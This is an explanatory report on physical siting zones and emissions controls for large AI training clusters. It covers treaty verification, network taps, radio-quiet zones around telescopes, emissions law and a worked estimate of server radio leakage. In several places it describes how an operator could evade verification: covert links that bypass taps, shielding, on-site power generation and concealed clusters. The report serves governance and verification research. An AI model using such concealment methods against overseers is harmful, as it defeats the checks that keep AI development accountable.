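# Physical exclusion zones and emissions controls for large AI compute facilities

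## What zones and emissions controls would have to do for AI clusters

A physical exclusion zone is an area from which a government or site owner bars certain equipment. An emissions control is a rule on the signals equipment gives off. Both are common outside AI. Regulators keep transmitters away from radio telescopes, security agencies ban phones from rooms where people handle secrets, and product rules cap the radio noise electronics may emit. Similar rules could in principle apply to training clusters, which are large sets of AI chips linked by a fast network to train one model together. These rules might limit where clusters are located or help outsiders check what clusters do.

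The emissions here are physical signals, mainly radio noise but also heat, sound and signals on power lines. Separate air pollution laws cover exhaust from a site's generators.

### The parts of a cluster

The basic component is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does the arithmetic. A server holds several GPUs, a rack is one cabinet of servers, and a pod is a group of racks wired as a unit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes the pod as the largest unit in which all the chips can exchange data at nearly uniform speed during training. Hardware has become so dense that these levels are less distinct. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that a single liquid-cooled rack of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system contains 72 GPUs.

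*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, by engineers at Meta (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), describes a working data centre in unusual detail. The 150-megawatt (MW) site has 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 MW each, with four data halls per building. Meta puts 36 GPUs in a rack and joins two racks into a pod. A back-end network carries 800 gigabits per second for each GPU through three levels of switches, so the chips can share their results during training. A slower front-end network handles general connections.

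Grid electricity passes through main switchboards of about 3 MW each, then through smaller switchboards to panels that feed the racks. Each GPU can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts, roughly what a small electric heater uses, and at that density the chips need liquid cooling. Because the buildings had no central supply of chilled water, Meta placed two racks of cooling equipment beside every rack of computers. The site is part of a planned 1-gigawatt (1,000 MW) cluster.

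The parts of an AI cluster sit close together because many of the cables linking them are short. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says copper links between racks reach about 3 metres and optical cables in the first layer of switches reach roughly 50 metres. Other fibre runs farther, between halls and buildings. A conventional cluster is therefore compact but very large, which makes it conceivable to regulate by location. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon facility at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW of computing power in November 2026. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

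### What a cluster gives off

Rapidly changing currents in a server's chips, circuit boards and power converters produce radio waves, which makes the server an "unintentional radiator" in radio regulation. These emissions can interfere with radio telescopes. *Radio quiet, please!* (van Driel, 2009) describes computers inside Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio waves, as a common sight at observatories. But radio telescopes are extremely sensitive, so this interference does not show that an ordinary receiver could pick out a cluster from a distance.

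Power cables carry a second signal away from the chip, because the current it draws rises and falls with its work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and found that the pattern of AI work lay mostly below about 20 kilohertz. They could tell training from other work, but only with a probe on the hardware. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in the simulated power draw of a whole facility.

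Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so a site that draws 150 MW must shed about 150 MW of heat, whatever its walls are made of. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists the equipment that removes this heat, including chillers, cooling towers, pumps and heat exchangers. It also lists the transformers, switchgear, backup batteries and generators on the electrical side.

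Much of the same machinery also makes noise. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) attributes a site's sound to cooling systems, generators and transformers. It predicts that most of the sound will be at low frequencies, some too low for people to hear, and cites reports of up to 60 decibels in nearby communities.

The decibel (dB) is a logarithmic measure of a ratio, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Engineers use it to measure shielding, meaning the metal walls, filters and baffles that weaken signals leaving a space. Shielding of 100 dB divides a signal's power by ten billion, so a one-watt radio signal inside would emerge as a tenth of a billionth of a watt. Sound levels use the same scale, with a very faint sound as the reference.

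### Checking what is declared and finding what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. It focuses on agreements between states that may not trust each other. For instance, two governments might agree that neither will train a model above a certain size, and each would then want evidence that the other had kept its word. In the literature, the "prover" is the side that owns the facility and must show compliance, and the "verifier" is the side that checks.

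Baker and colleagues say the verifier must confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and must also rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) had earlier drawn a similar distinction between unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. For rules about places and signals, the useful distinction is between declared clusters, which their owners have reported to the body that checks the rules, and undeclared ones.

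At a declared cluster, the verifier has access but worries that information might enter or leave unseen. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting network taps, devices that copy traffic for checking, on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. Their device records a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint. If the verifier later asks for the underlying data, the prover cannot substitute something else without changing the fingerprint. The scheme works only if the taps capture all the traffic. A covert link would let the prover bypass them and send out the results of a secret workload, and Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is guarding the site against such links.

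An undeclared cluster poses the opposite problem. The verifier has no access, does not know where to look, and wants as much signal as possible to escape. Network taps are useless here. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their tap design, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on a similar scheme, says the scheme fails if a government and its companies can work together to build data centres unknown to the verifier.

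Researchers are more hopeful about verifying declared clusters than about finding hidden ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden clusters will be the first part of a verification regime to fail. They estimate that outsiders can still find most unconcealed facilities with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about 10 MW, but that the odds fall sharply below that size. They could not rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

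Heat emissions can help reveal secret data centres because satellites can look for them. Sensors for sound, vibration and radio noise have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site rather than to search a country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, partly because secret data centres may be so hard to detect.

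### Four designs that are easy to confuse

"A zone for AI clusters" or "a limit on their emissions" could refer to any of four rules, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

A *siting zone* is an area where large compute facilities are barred, or the only area where they are allowed. This is the one design that can constrain AI work directly, and how much it does so depends on where the zones are drawn. A city that requires data centres to be set back from houses moves a cluster without making it smaller. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* recommends local setbacks of this kind. It cites a 30-foot landscaped strip in Phoenix, Arizona, and recommends at least half a mile between data centres and residential zones. A national or international rule that confined large clusters to a few named sites, with a cap on each, would constrain AI work much more.

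Confinement would also help with verification. Any large cluster outside the named sites would break the rule, so an inspector who found one would not need to work out what it had been computing. The main weakness is that training need not happen in one place. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, so a rule that covers only large buildings could miss a large training run.

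Some zones are meant to support AI development rather than restrain it. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes areas of the United States where the federal government would speed up the construction of clusters of at least 5 gigawatts in return for security commitments from the companies.

A *device exclusion area* is a place where nobody may bring unapproved electronic devices. Around a declared cluster, it would be meant to remove the device at the other end of a covert link, such as a receiver in a visitor's bag or in a van by the fence. The chips would run as before, so the rule would not limit AI work. It would support verification, but only at sites the verifier already knows about.

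An *emissions ceiling* sets a maximum strength for the signals that leave a building. It adds some cost, but a cluster behind metal walls trains models as well as one without them, so a ceiling does not limit AI work in a way that matters to an agreement on AI. It is useful for checking declared clusters, because if very little signal can cross the walls, very little data can cross them except through the tapped cables. The ceiling would have to cover deliberate signals from hidden transmitters as well as accidental noise, and the verifier would have to test the walls periodically.

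A *duty not to hide emissions* would require operators to leave their facilities observable from outside. It might forbid unexplained shielding, or private power supplies that keep a site's demand out of the electricity company's records. This rule, too, places no limits on AI work and serves verification, mostly the search for undeclared clusters. It would do little to deter anyone who has already decided to break the agreement by building a secret cluster, but it would make concealment itself a violation. An inspector who found a large metal-lined hall with its own generators would therefore have a case without knowing what had run there.

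### Shielding against detection

The emissions ceiling conflicts with the duty not to hide emissions. Shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 dB weakens both a smuggled transmitter's signal and the servers' own noise. If a verifier requires shielding, an antenna outside loses most of what it could have picked up, but forbidding shielding leaves a path open for covert links. If shielding became standard in every data centre, a shielded building would also no longer look suspicious.

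The two rules would not conflict if the ceiling applied only to declared clusters and the duty not to hide emissions applied to all other buildings. At a declared cluster, the verifier can have inspectors and meters inside, so it could do without monitoring emissions from outside. However, an extra, unreported hall behind the same shielding would be hard to detect from outside, so inspectors would need access to the whole site.

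The conflict is also much sharper for some emissions than for others. Metal walls stop radio waves, padding and mounts can deaden sound and vibration, and filters can strip fast signals from a power cable. None of these removes the heat or reduces total electricity demand, so complying with a shielding rule does not disguise either one. An operator can disguise them separately, for example by generating power on site.

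### The present position

Existing radio and security rules serve other purposes. A radio-quiet zone, for example, is a recognised area where radio rules are stricter than usual to protect sensitive receivers. According to the *Quiet Skies Report* (2025), the best-known American one dates from 1958 and covers about 34,000 square kilometres of West Virginia, Virginia and Maryland, where it limits interference to the Green Bank Telescope. Such a zone protects a receiver from surrounding emissions, whereas a verifier wants to either detect or suppress the emissions from a particular source, the AI cluster.

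Proposals for AI agreements mostly focus on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would limit the scale of training and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use. Shielding is a supporting measure. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures around pods so that a prover cannot send data past the network taps.

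As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed a radio-quiet zone for AI clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories, from export controls to whistleblower protection, and none is a radio-quiet zone. Only one of the eight proposals, by Scher and Thiergart, includes sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions. The closest policy to a siting zone is a requirement to gather chips into monitored facilities. It appears only in MIRI's draft agreement and is more about who monitors the chips than where they are.

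## How radio-quiet zones protect telescopes

A radio-quiet zone is designed around a telescope whose location is known. Its designers decide how much interference the telescope can tolerate, calculate how much signals weaken on the way to it, and draw a boundary around the area where ordinary transmitters could exceed that limit. The regulator or the observatory then reviews new transmitters inside the boundary, often for decades, because a large telescope may operate for 50 years or more.

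The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use between countries, published the main guide to the method, *Characteristics of radio quiet zones*, in 2021. In the guide, the ITU stresses that a quiet zone still has some radio noise, because telescopes will always have to coexist with some man-made devices.

### Setting the threshold

A modern radio telescope is about 15 orders of magnitude more sensitive than a mobile phone. Its receiver also produces noise of its own, so astronomers find a faint source by averaging that noise until a small extra contribution from the sky stands out. ITU gives the faintest signal a telescope can detect as

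ΔS = kT / (A√(tΔf))

Here ΔS is the signal's strength per unit of area and frequency, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the system's noise expressed as a temperature, and A is the telescope's effective collecting area. t is the observing time, and Δf is the width of the frequency band. Because ΔS falls with the square root of the observing time, a telescope must observe 100 times as long to detect a signal ten times fainter.

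The ITU's *Protection criteria used for radio astronomical measurements* (2003), usually called Recommendation RA.769, bases its interference threshold on this sensitivity. Interference counts as harmful once its power reaches 10% of the smallest change in power the receiver can detect in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. In the band from 1,400 to 1,427 MHz, where astronomers observe hydrogen, a receiver using the whole band can detect a change of about one part in 230,000 of its own noise in that time, so the threshold is one part in 2.3 million. Spanish law, which protects the Yebes Observatory east of Madrid, sets the limit for this band at a billionth of a billionth of a watt per square metre.

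RA.769 also assumes that interference enters through a dish's side lobes, the weak responses outside the main beam, because the dish points at the sky and signals from the ground normally arrive from the side. It assumes the dish picks up these signals no better than an antenna that receives equally from every direction. Dish size improves only the main beam, so large and small dishes have the same threshold. Arrays of widely spaced antennas can tolerate more interference, since a ground signal reaches each antenna with a different delay and partly cancels out. The ITU puts this extra tolerance at about 20 dB for arrays tens of kilometres across and about 40 dB for antennas much farther apart.

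Some observatories could reasonably ask for a stricter limit, because astronomers now observe for days at a time and over much wider bands than RA.769 assumes. ITU says that several days of observing can make a telescope 30 dB more sensitive than the recommendation allows for, although its own formula gives only about 10 dB for three days.

### Calculating how much a signal weakens

With nothing in the way, a radio signal weakens only because it spreads out. The standard formula for this free-space loss is

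L = 32.4 + 20 log f + 20 log d

where L is the loss in decibels, f is the frequency in MHz, d is the distance in kilometres and the logarithms are to base ten. Ten times the distance adds 20 dB. At 1,400 MHz, a signal loses about 135 dB over 100 km.

That is far too little to protect a telescope. In open space, a one-watt transmitter in the hydrogen band would have to be about 280,000 km away, nearly three-quarters of the distance to the Moon, before its signal fell to the Spanish limit. Hills and the curve of the Earth have to provide the rest of the protection. In the 1950s, American astronomers surveyed 25 places for a national site and chose Green Bank, West Virginia. They wanted a valley surrounded by as many mountain ranges as possible, with few neighbours, no view of high-voltage lines, and telescopes at least 50 miles from any city.

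Terrain can block much of the interference that would otherwise reach a telescope. In measurements at the Dominion Radio Astrophysical Observatory near Penticton, Canada, even small hills added more than 50 dB of loss at 408 MHz. Hills provide less shielding at lower frequencies because the radio waves bend over them more easily. A single wind turbine on a ridge can also undo the shielding by reflecting signals down into the valley.

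Designers of quiet zones assume that radio signals will weaken very little before reaching the telescope, whereas phone network designers assume that signals will weaken a lot, so that calls still get through on a bad day. Zone designers do not plan for the very worst case, however. They accept some interference to keep the boundary workable for other people. In some weather, layers of the atmosphere trap radio waves and carry them 250 to 300 km, an effect called ducting. The ITU warns that allowing for ducting can push separation distances to several hundred kilometres, which is impractical. The Australian regulator left it out for that reason when it drew zones around the country's older telescopes.

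### Drawing the boundary

The designers then work backwards from the threshold at the telescope to find how far away transmitters must be. In Western Australia, they took a television transmitter on a 50-metre mast as the most troublesome likely source between 520 and 820 MHz. Its signal needed to lose about 249 dB to meet the threshold. Free-space loss over 190 km accounts for about 134 dB, leaving 115 dB for the terrain and the Earth's curvature. A computer model that included a map of the land showed where a transmitter would still exceed the threshold, and a circle with a radius of 190 km roughly covered that area. The designers repeated this for each band and got radii from 260 km at the lowest frequencies to 100 km at the highest.

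A threshold applies at a specific reference point, which for a single dish is usually the focus of the telescope. Newer telescopes can consist of many antennas spread over a wide area, so one point is not enough. Western Australia therefore added a second, much looser limit in 2014 that applies everywhere within 50 km of the centre. This limit is meant to stop strong signals from overloading the receivers.

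Regulators use two main kinds of rule within the boundary. In a restricted zone, they ban all or nearly all transmitters. In a coordination zone, which is usually much larger, anyone who wants to operate a transmitter must first submit it for review. Many countries put a restricted zone inside a coordination zone.

The size of a zone also depends on who else wants to use the frequencies. Mexico bars other radio systems that use 70 to 350 GHz within 100 km of its Large Millimeter Telescope, a circle that includes the cities of Puebla and Veracruz. It can do this because few systems operate above 70 GHz. By contrast, Australia's regulator left the busiest bands out of its zones near Hobart and Canberra. Those zones are also weak because applicants, though they must notify the national science agency, CSIRO, can reject any change it proposes. Even so, many transmitters met the threshold as planned,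 and other applicants agreed to move to a different channel.

### The US National Radio Quiet Zone

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses non-federal transmitters, and a committee of federal radio users created the zone around Green Bank in 1958. The zone also protects a Navy receiving station at Sugar Grove. Roughly 600,000 people live inside it.

The National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *National Radio Quiet Zone* sets out limits on the power that reaches the focus of the Green Bank Telescope, about 140 metres above the ground, within a 20-kilohertz band.

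| Transmitter's frequency | Limit at the telescope (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Below 54 MHz | 10⁻⁸ |
| 54 to 108 MHz | 10⁻¹² |
| 108 to 470 MHz | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 470 to 1,000 MHz | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Above 1,000 MHz | 10⁻¹⁷ times the square of the frequency in GHz |

The limit below 54 MHz is a billion times looser than the one between 470 and 1,000 MHz, so a signal there can meet the limit and still be strong by a telescope's standards, though the Green Bank Telescope does not observe below about 100 MHz. Inside the bands reserved for astronomy, the RA.769 thresholds apply instead. Above 1,000 MHz, the limit in ITU's guide depends on the square of the frequency. A newer version of NRAO's page omits the square, which would make the limit ten times stricter at 10 GHz.

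The FCC's *Quiet zones* (2021) reproduces the federal rule. Anyone planning a new or modified station at a permanent fixed location must write to the observatory with the antenna's position, height and direction, and the station's channel, signal type and power. The FCC then allows 20 days for comments or objections, or proceeds at once if the applicant already has the observatory's written consent.

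The observatory's staff first test the proposal against a worst case, which often ignores the direction the antenna points. If the proposal fails, the applicant supplies more detail and may have to turn the antenna, move it behind a hill or change its frequency. NRAO reports that the two sides can almost always find a technical solution. It adds that its office has no authority over licences and can only comment. According to the ITU, federal agencies have sided with the observatory in most of the disputes that reached them.

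Applications cover 2,000 or more facilities in a typical year, and one person handles them full time with help from a few engineers. The staff compare each transmitter with the limit separately, so the limit does not cap the total from all of them. A thousand transmitters that each just passed could together exceed the limit by 30 dB.

This process resembles the declaration systems proposed for AI agreements, in that owners disclose technical details to an outside reviewer before they start operating. However, the federal zone requires review only of fixed, licensed transmitters. It does not cover aircraft, satellites, unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers, or unintentional radiators. The owner of a data centre in the zone would have to notify Green Bank about a licensed microwave link on the roof, but not about the servers.

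### West Virginia's ten-mile zone

State law covers part of that gap. The Radio Astronomy Zoning Act, in the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code Chapter 37A*, applies to electrical equipment near any radio astronomy facility in the state. The act dates from 1956, two years before the federal zone, according to the bill history in the Legislature's *Violations of article*.

Within two miles of a telescope's receiving equipment, the Act bans operating any electrical equipment that interferes with reception. Out to ten miles, it limits the radio field strength near the electrical equipment. Less than three miles from the telescope, the limit is 10 microvolts per metre, measured ten feet from the source. Between nine and ten miles, it is 9 microvolts per metre at fifty feet, which allows a stronger source because the field weakens with distance.

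The Act sets eight such limits, measured at four different distances. They can be compared because a radio field in open space weakens in proportion to distance. Converted to a distance of ten feet, the limits start at 10 microvolts per metre and rise by 5 with each mile from the telescope, up to 45. Equipment that just meets the limit at the inner edge of any ring would therefore produce the same field at the telescope, about a hundredth of a microvolt per metre. In effect, the legislature chose a threshold at the telescope and translated it into limits that an inspector can check beside the equipment.

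The Act is therefore a working example of an emissions ceiling. It exempts equipment that its owner has built or shielded so that it does not interfere, as well as equipment that was there before the telescope began operating and its replacements.

The fines are small. A person who knowingly breaks the law owes $50, plus $50 for each day of knowing operation after written notice from the county prosecutor. A data centre that ignored the notice for a year would owe less than $20,000. The stronger sanction is an injunction. If the prosecutor or the state's attorney general asks for one, the circuit court must order the equipment switched off.

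The observatory applies tighter rules on its own land. According to WV Explorer's *National Radio Quiet Zone*, only diesel vehicles may enter the innermost area, because the spark plugs in petrol engines generate radio noise. These rules matter because most new cases of interference, the ITU finds, come from equipment on an observatory's own grounds.

### Who is regulated, and how far out

Other countries have similar layers of protection, but their coverage differs. The distances below come from the ITU, except West Virginia's ten miles.

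| Zone | Licensed transmitters | Unlicensed devices | Electrical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank, United States | Review of fixed transmitters across 34,000 sq km | No federal review | Field limits within 10 miles (16 km) |
| Murchison, Western Australia | Almost none within 70 km; review out to 100–260 km, depending on frequency | Must not interfere within 70 km | Emissions plans for new mining work within 70 km |
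| Karoo, South Africa | None in a core of 134 sq km except for astronomy; permits across about 107,000 sq km | Permit required within 50 km | Permit required above 100 kVA within 30 km |
| ALMA, Chile | None in the telescope's bands within 30 km; review out to 120 km | No specific rule listed | No specific rule listed |
| FAST, China | None within 5 km; review out to 30 km | No specific rule listed | No specific rule listed |

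The guide's chapter on China lists a 30 km radio-quiet zone around FAST, a 500-metre dish in Guizhou province, but its international summary lists 75 km. Chile's rules date from 2004 and protect ALMA, an array 5,000 metres above sea level in uninhabited desert, where household electronics are of little concern.

Almost everywhere, controls on licensed transmitters reach much farther than those on unintentional radiators, mainly because a transmitter is built to send a signal a long way, whereas a machine's stray noise is usually much weaker. The Murchison observatory's rules for its own equipment show how quickly the problem fades with distance. In addition to a US military emissions standard, they require 80 dB of shielding for equipment within 1 km of another group's telescope, 20 dB between 1 and 10 km, and no extra shielding beyond 10 km.

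Some sources of interference are also easier to regulate than others. A regulator knows where licensed transmitters are because their owners had to apply, but it has no similar record of household devices such as microwave ovens. At Penticton, officials found it extremely difficult to control electronics in nearby houses, and politically counterproductive to try. The ITU considers industrial equipment easier to deal with because it operates under more controlled conditions and tighter regulation. A training cluster has one operator, a fixed address and a very large power connection, so it would be much easier to regulate than household devices. A wide zone against its stray emissions would be practical to administer, though hard to justify on astronomical grounds.

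Some existing rules would already cover a large data centre. South Africa requires a permit for new electrical equipment and infrastructure rated above 100 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 100 kilowatts) within 30 km of the Square Kilometre Array telescope. The 72 GPUs in one of Meta's pods can draw about 86 kilowatts alone, so a few pods would put a facility well over the threshold. The authority assesses the expected interference and decides how far away the equipment must be. Officials can read the power rating from a plan before anyone builds or measures anything.

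In Western Australia, a company that wants to mine or explore within 70 km of the Murchison observatory must file a radio emissions management plan, except in areas where the state has barred new mining. The plan lists the electrical equipment and vehicles, and where and when they will operate. CSIRO then advises the state government on whether the work would meet the telescope's limits. Some companies abandoned their projects after learning of the requirements. A rule on data centre emissions could work similarly, with the operator listing its equipment in advance and an outside body estimating what emissions would escape.

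Spain requires industrial facilities, high-voltage lines and railways to be at least 1 km from the antennas at Yebes and the IRAM telescope near Granada. This creates a small siting zone around each site, because the rule applies whether or not they would cause interference.

Puerto Rico's rules for the former Arecibo telescope show the trouble with more general wording. In 1960, they restricted any "machinery, mechanism, instrument or device" that might interfere with reception. By 1989, the authorities had to clarify this by listing 12 kinds of equipment, including arc welders, neon signs and defective household appliances. The ITU expects such lists to keep growing. West Virginia's field limits and South Africa's power rating avoid that problem because they apply to equipment nobody had thought of when the rules were written.

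### Protecting the regulator's own receivers

American quiet zones protect astronomy and "other facilities that are highly sensitive to interference" (Federal Register, 2004). One such facility is Table Mountain in Colorado, which the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Coordination of Transmitters Near the Radio Quiet Zone* describes as a site for research on how radio waves travel.

The same federal rule protects the FCC's radio monitoring stations. FindLaw's copy of the regulations lists sites including Allegan in Michigan, Belfast in Maine and Canandaigua in New York. If a proposed fixed station could produce a field above 10 millivolts per metre at one of these sites, the FCC may examine the application and restrict how much the proposed station radiates toward it.

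The FCC recommends that applicants consult it in advance about any station within 1.5 miles. The distance increases with the station's power, to 3 miles at 50 watts, 10 miles at one kilowatt and 50 miles at 25 kilowatts. Consultation is voluntary, and the FCC does not check whether it took place, but an applicant who skips it risks having to modify the station later.

The protection around radio monitoring stations is the closest precedent for a zone that protects an inspector's equipment, but its limits are very loose. It allows a field of 10 millivolts per metre, which carries about 26 billion times as much power as Green Bank allows between 470 and 1,000 MHz. Monitoring stations are used mainly to detect transmitters, so they can work amid signals that would ruin an astronomical observation. A verifier trying to detect the faint radio noise of servers from a distance would probably need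 limits much closer to a telescope's.

### Satellites, the Moon and international law

National governments create quiet zones, and none restricts satellite transmissions. Restricting them is difficult partly because satellites reach such large areas. A satellite at an altitude of 1,200 km is visible from up to 4,000 km away, and its beam may cover an area hundreds or thousands of kilometres across, so keeping the beam off a quiet zone can mean cutting off service to a much larger region. Aircraft pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Green Bank has a no-fly zone with a radius of 2.5 miles (4 km), but the ITU estimates that a zone would need to be 800 km across to keep every airliner below a telescope's horizon.

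The main international rules protecting astronomy in certain frequency bands are the Radio Regulations, a treaty that governments revise at World Radiocommunication Conferences. The treaty incorporates ITU's *Protection criteria used for radio astronomical measurements* (RA.769, 2003) by reference, according to that document's status page. A quiet zone protects many frequencies outside the astronomy bands, where the treaty offers telescopes much less protection.

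Governments will consider changing this at the next conference, in 2027. Agenda item 1.16 covers the combined interference from satellites that move across the sky, and the technical and regulatory measures that would protect telescopes in specific quiet zones and in the astronomy bands worldwide (Indermuehle and Williams, 2025, *WRC-27 agenda item 1.16*, presented at an ITU session). Uganda's communications regulator, the UCC, describes the aim as developing protections within the Radio Regulations themselves (*National Preparatory Committee towards WRC-27 Agenda Item 1.16 Brief*, 2026).

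The quiet-zone studies so far cover only two observatory sites, according to GSOA's *WRC-27 Agenda Item 1.16* (2025), a brief from a satellite industry association. Preparations for the conference were still under way when Fleury (2026) presented *Agenda item 1.16* to an aviation workshop in Lima at the end of August. If the conference adopts rules for quiet zones, operators in one country would for the first time have to respect a zone that another country established.

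The far side of the Moon is exceptionally quiet because the Moon blocks radio noise from Earth. The international Radio Regulations prohibit emissions there that would harm radio astronomy, except in bands needed for space research and related work. Governments agreed on this zone before anyone had built an observatory there, which distinguishes it from the zones on Earth.

Radio astronomy on the Moon may soon face more radio transmissions. The ITU's *Study Group 7 overview* (2025) lists another item for the 2027 conference, on new frequencies for communication on the lunar surface and between the surface and lunar orbit. In September 2026, the Committee on Radio Astronomy Frequencies submitted a working document to the ITU for a planned report on radio astronomy facilities on the Moon.

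## How much radio energy a cluster leaks and how far shielding hides it

A server that just meets the legal limit on stray emissions radiates less than a millionth of a watt at any one frequency. A radio telescope can still detect that from many kilometres away, and a cluster contains thousands of servers. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the radio noise from a modern AI rack or a whole AI data centre, so any estimate has to start from the legal limits or from observatories that run large computers beside their telescopes.

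### Why servers radiate

Any electric current that changes quickly produces radio waves. The steadiest source in a server is its clock, a signal that switches on and off at a fixed rate to synchronize the chips. A 100 MHz clock also produces energy at multiples of that frequency, such as 200 and 300 MHz, called harmonics. Memory chips and data links switch billions of times a second in patterns that depend on the data, so their noise covers a wide range of frequencies. Power converters, which lower the supply voltage to the roughly one volt a chip needs, switch the current on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second or more, and their harmonics can extend past 100 MHz.

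A chip is too small to radiate well at most of these frequencies. Cables, circuit boards and gaps in metal cases act as its antennas, and they work best when their length is a large fraction of the wavelength. At 30 MHz, a quarter of a wavelength is 2.5 metres, about as long as a cable between racks. At 1,413 MHz, in the middle of the band where astronomers observe hydrogen, it is about 5 centimetres, so even a small gap beside a loose cover can leak. The ITU describes the typical emission as broad noise with narrow spikes on top that change over time.

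### What the law allows

In the United States, Part 15 of the FCC's rules limits the radio field a device may produce at a set distance. eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* lists the current values. Most servers are Class A devices, meaning equipment sold for commercial or industrial use. Home equipment must meet tighter limits, which the FCC specifies at a distance of 3 metres instead of 10. The middle column below converts the home limits to 10 metres for comparison.

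| Frequency (MHz) | Home equipment at 3 m (microvolts per metre) | The same limit at 10 m | Class A at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 88 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| 88 to 216 | 150 | 45 | 150 |
| 216 to 960 | 200 | 60 | 210 |
| Above 960 | 500 | 150 | 300 |

Most other countries base their rules on CISPR 32, a standard from an international committee on radio interference. Its Class A limits at 10 metres are about 100 microvolts per metre from 30 to 230 MHz and 224 from 230 to 1,000 MHz, according to EMC's *EN 55032 / CISPR 32 Class A RE Limits*. Rohde & Schwarz (2021), a maker of test equipment, reports that an October 2019 revision relaxed the CISPR limits between 1 and 3 GHz by 4 dB to match the FCC's Part 15. The FCC also accepts an older CISPR standard as an alternative to most of its own limits.

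These limits protect ordinary radio and television reception. Interference Technology's *Introduction to EMC Radiated Emission Measurements* explains that the 3-metre distance represents a business with a small computer next door to an apartment with a television or radio. West Virginia's law protecting the Green Bank telescope is much stricter. At ten feet, a server that just meets the Class A limit produces 300 to 1,000 microvolts per metre, depending on the frequency. The state allows 10 to 45, depending on how far the equipment is from the telescope. Such a server would need shielding to operate legally anywhere within ten miles of Green Bank. In the innermost ring that has a field limit, it would need up to 40 dB of shielding.

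Below 30 MHz, regulators mainly limit the noise that equipment puts onto its cables. A chart from IEEE 802, the committee behind the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, lists the older CISPR limits for Class A equipment as 79 decibels above a microvolt (about 9 millivolts) on the power cable, falling to 73 (about 4.5 millivolts) at higher frequencies. The limits begin at 150 kHz, so they do not restrict the signals below about 20 kHz where Gargiulo and Kulp found the pattern of AI work.

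These rules apply to each device separately, so they don't cap computing. An operator can fill a hall with 10,000 compliant servers even though their combined noise is 10,000 times the limit for one. Part 15's table has no limit for a room, a building or a site.

Large installations get some special treatment. If a manufacturer can measure a system only where it is installed, the FCC asks for tests at three or more representative sites. It can also order operators to switch off a device that causes harmful interference, even if the device passed its tests. In the European Union, a 2014 directive treats equipment permanently assembled in one place as a "fixed installation". Its builders must follow good engineering practice, and the authorities can demand evidence of compliance if neighbours complain. A large data centre could therefore face action over its total radio noise, but generally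 only after someone notices a problem.

### A worked example

To compare the product limits with a telescope's needs, ITU fitted a simple curve to the CISPR values:

S = −10 ln(f) − 125

S is the strength of a device's noise 30 metres away, in decibels relative to one watt per square metre per hertz. The frequency f is in MHz, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a server radiates exactly at this level in every direction. The telescope has a clear view of it, the signal weakens only by spreading out, and the server's building blocks nothing. At 1,413 MHz, S is about −197.5. ITU's interference threshold at that frequency is −255 for continuum observations, in which astronomers measure the total power across a whole band. The server's noise at 30 metres is therefore 57.5 dB too strong. Since a signal loses 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, the noise falls to the threshold at

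30 m × 10^(57.5/20) ≈ 22 km

A cluster of 10,000 of these servers emits 40 dB more noise than a single server, because their noise is unsynchronised and so their powers add. In empty space, the cluster's noise would stay above the threshold out to about 2,200 km. On Earth, over smooth ground, the horizon blocks the line of sight between the top of a 20-metre building and a receiver 50 metres up after about 48 km. The noise would still be about 33 dB above the threshold at that distance, so the curve of the Earth, or hills, would have to weaken it by that much more to bring it down to the threshold.

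Shielding greatly shortens the range. With walls that provide 100 dB of shielding, the noise from all 10,000 servers is about 2.5 dB below the threshold at 30 metres. This calculation treats the cluster as a single point, which is unrealistic so close to a large building. Still, it suggests the noise would drop below the threshold somewhere near the site fence.

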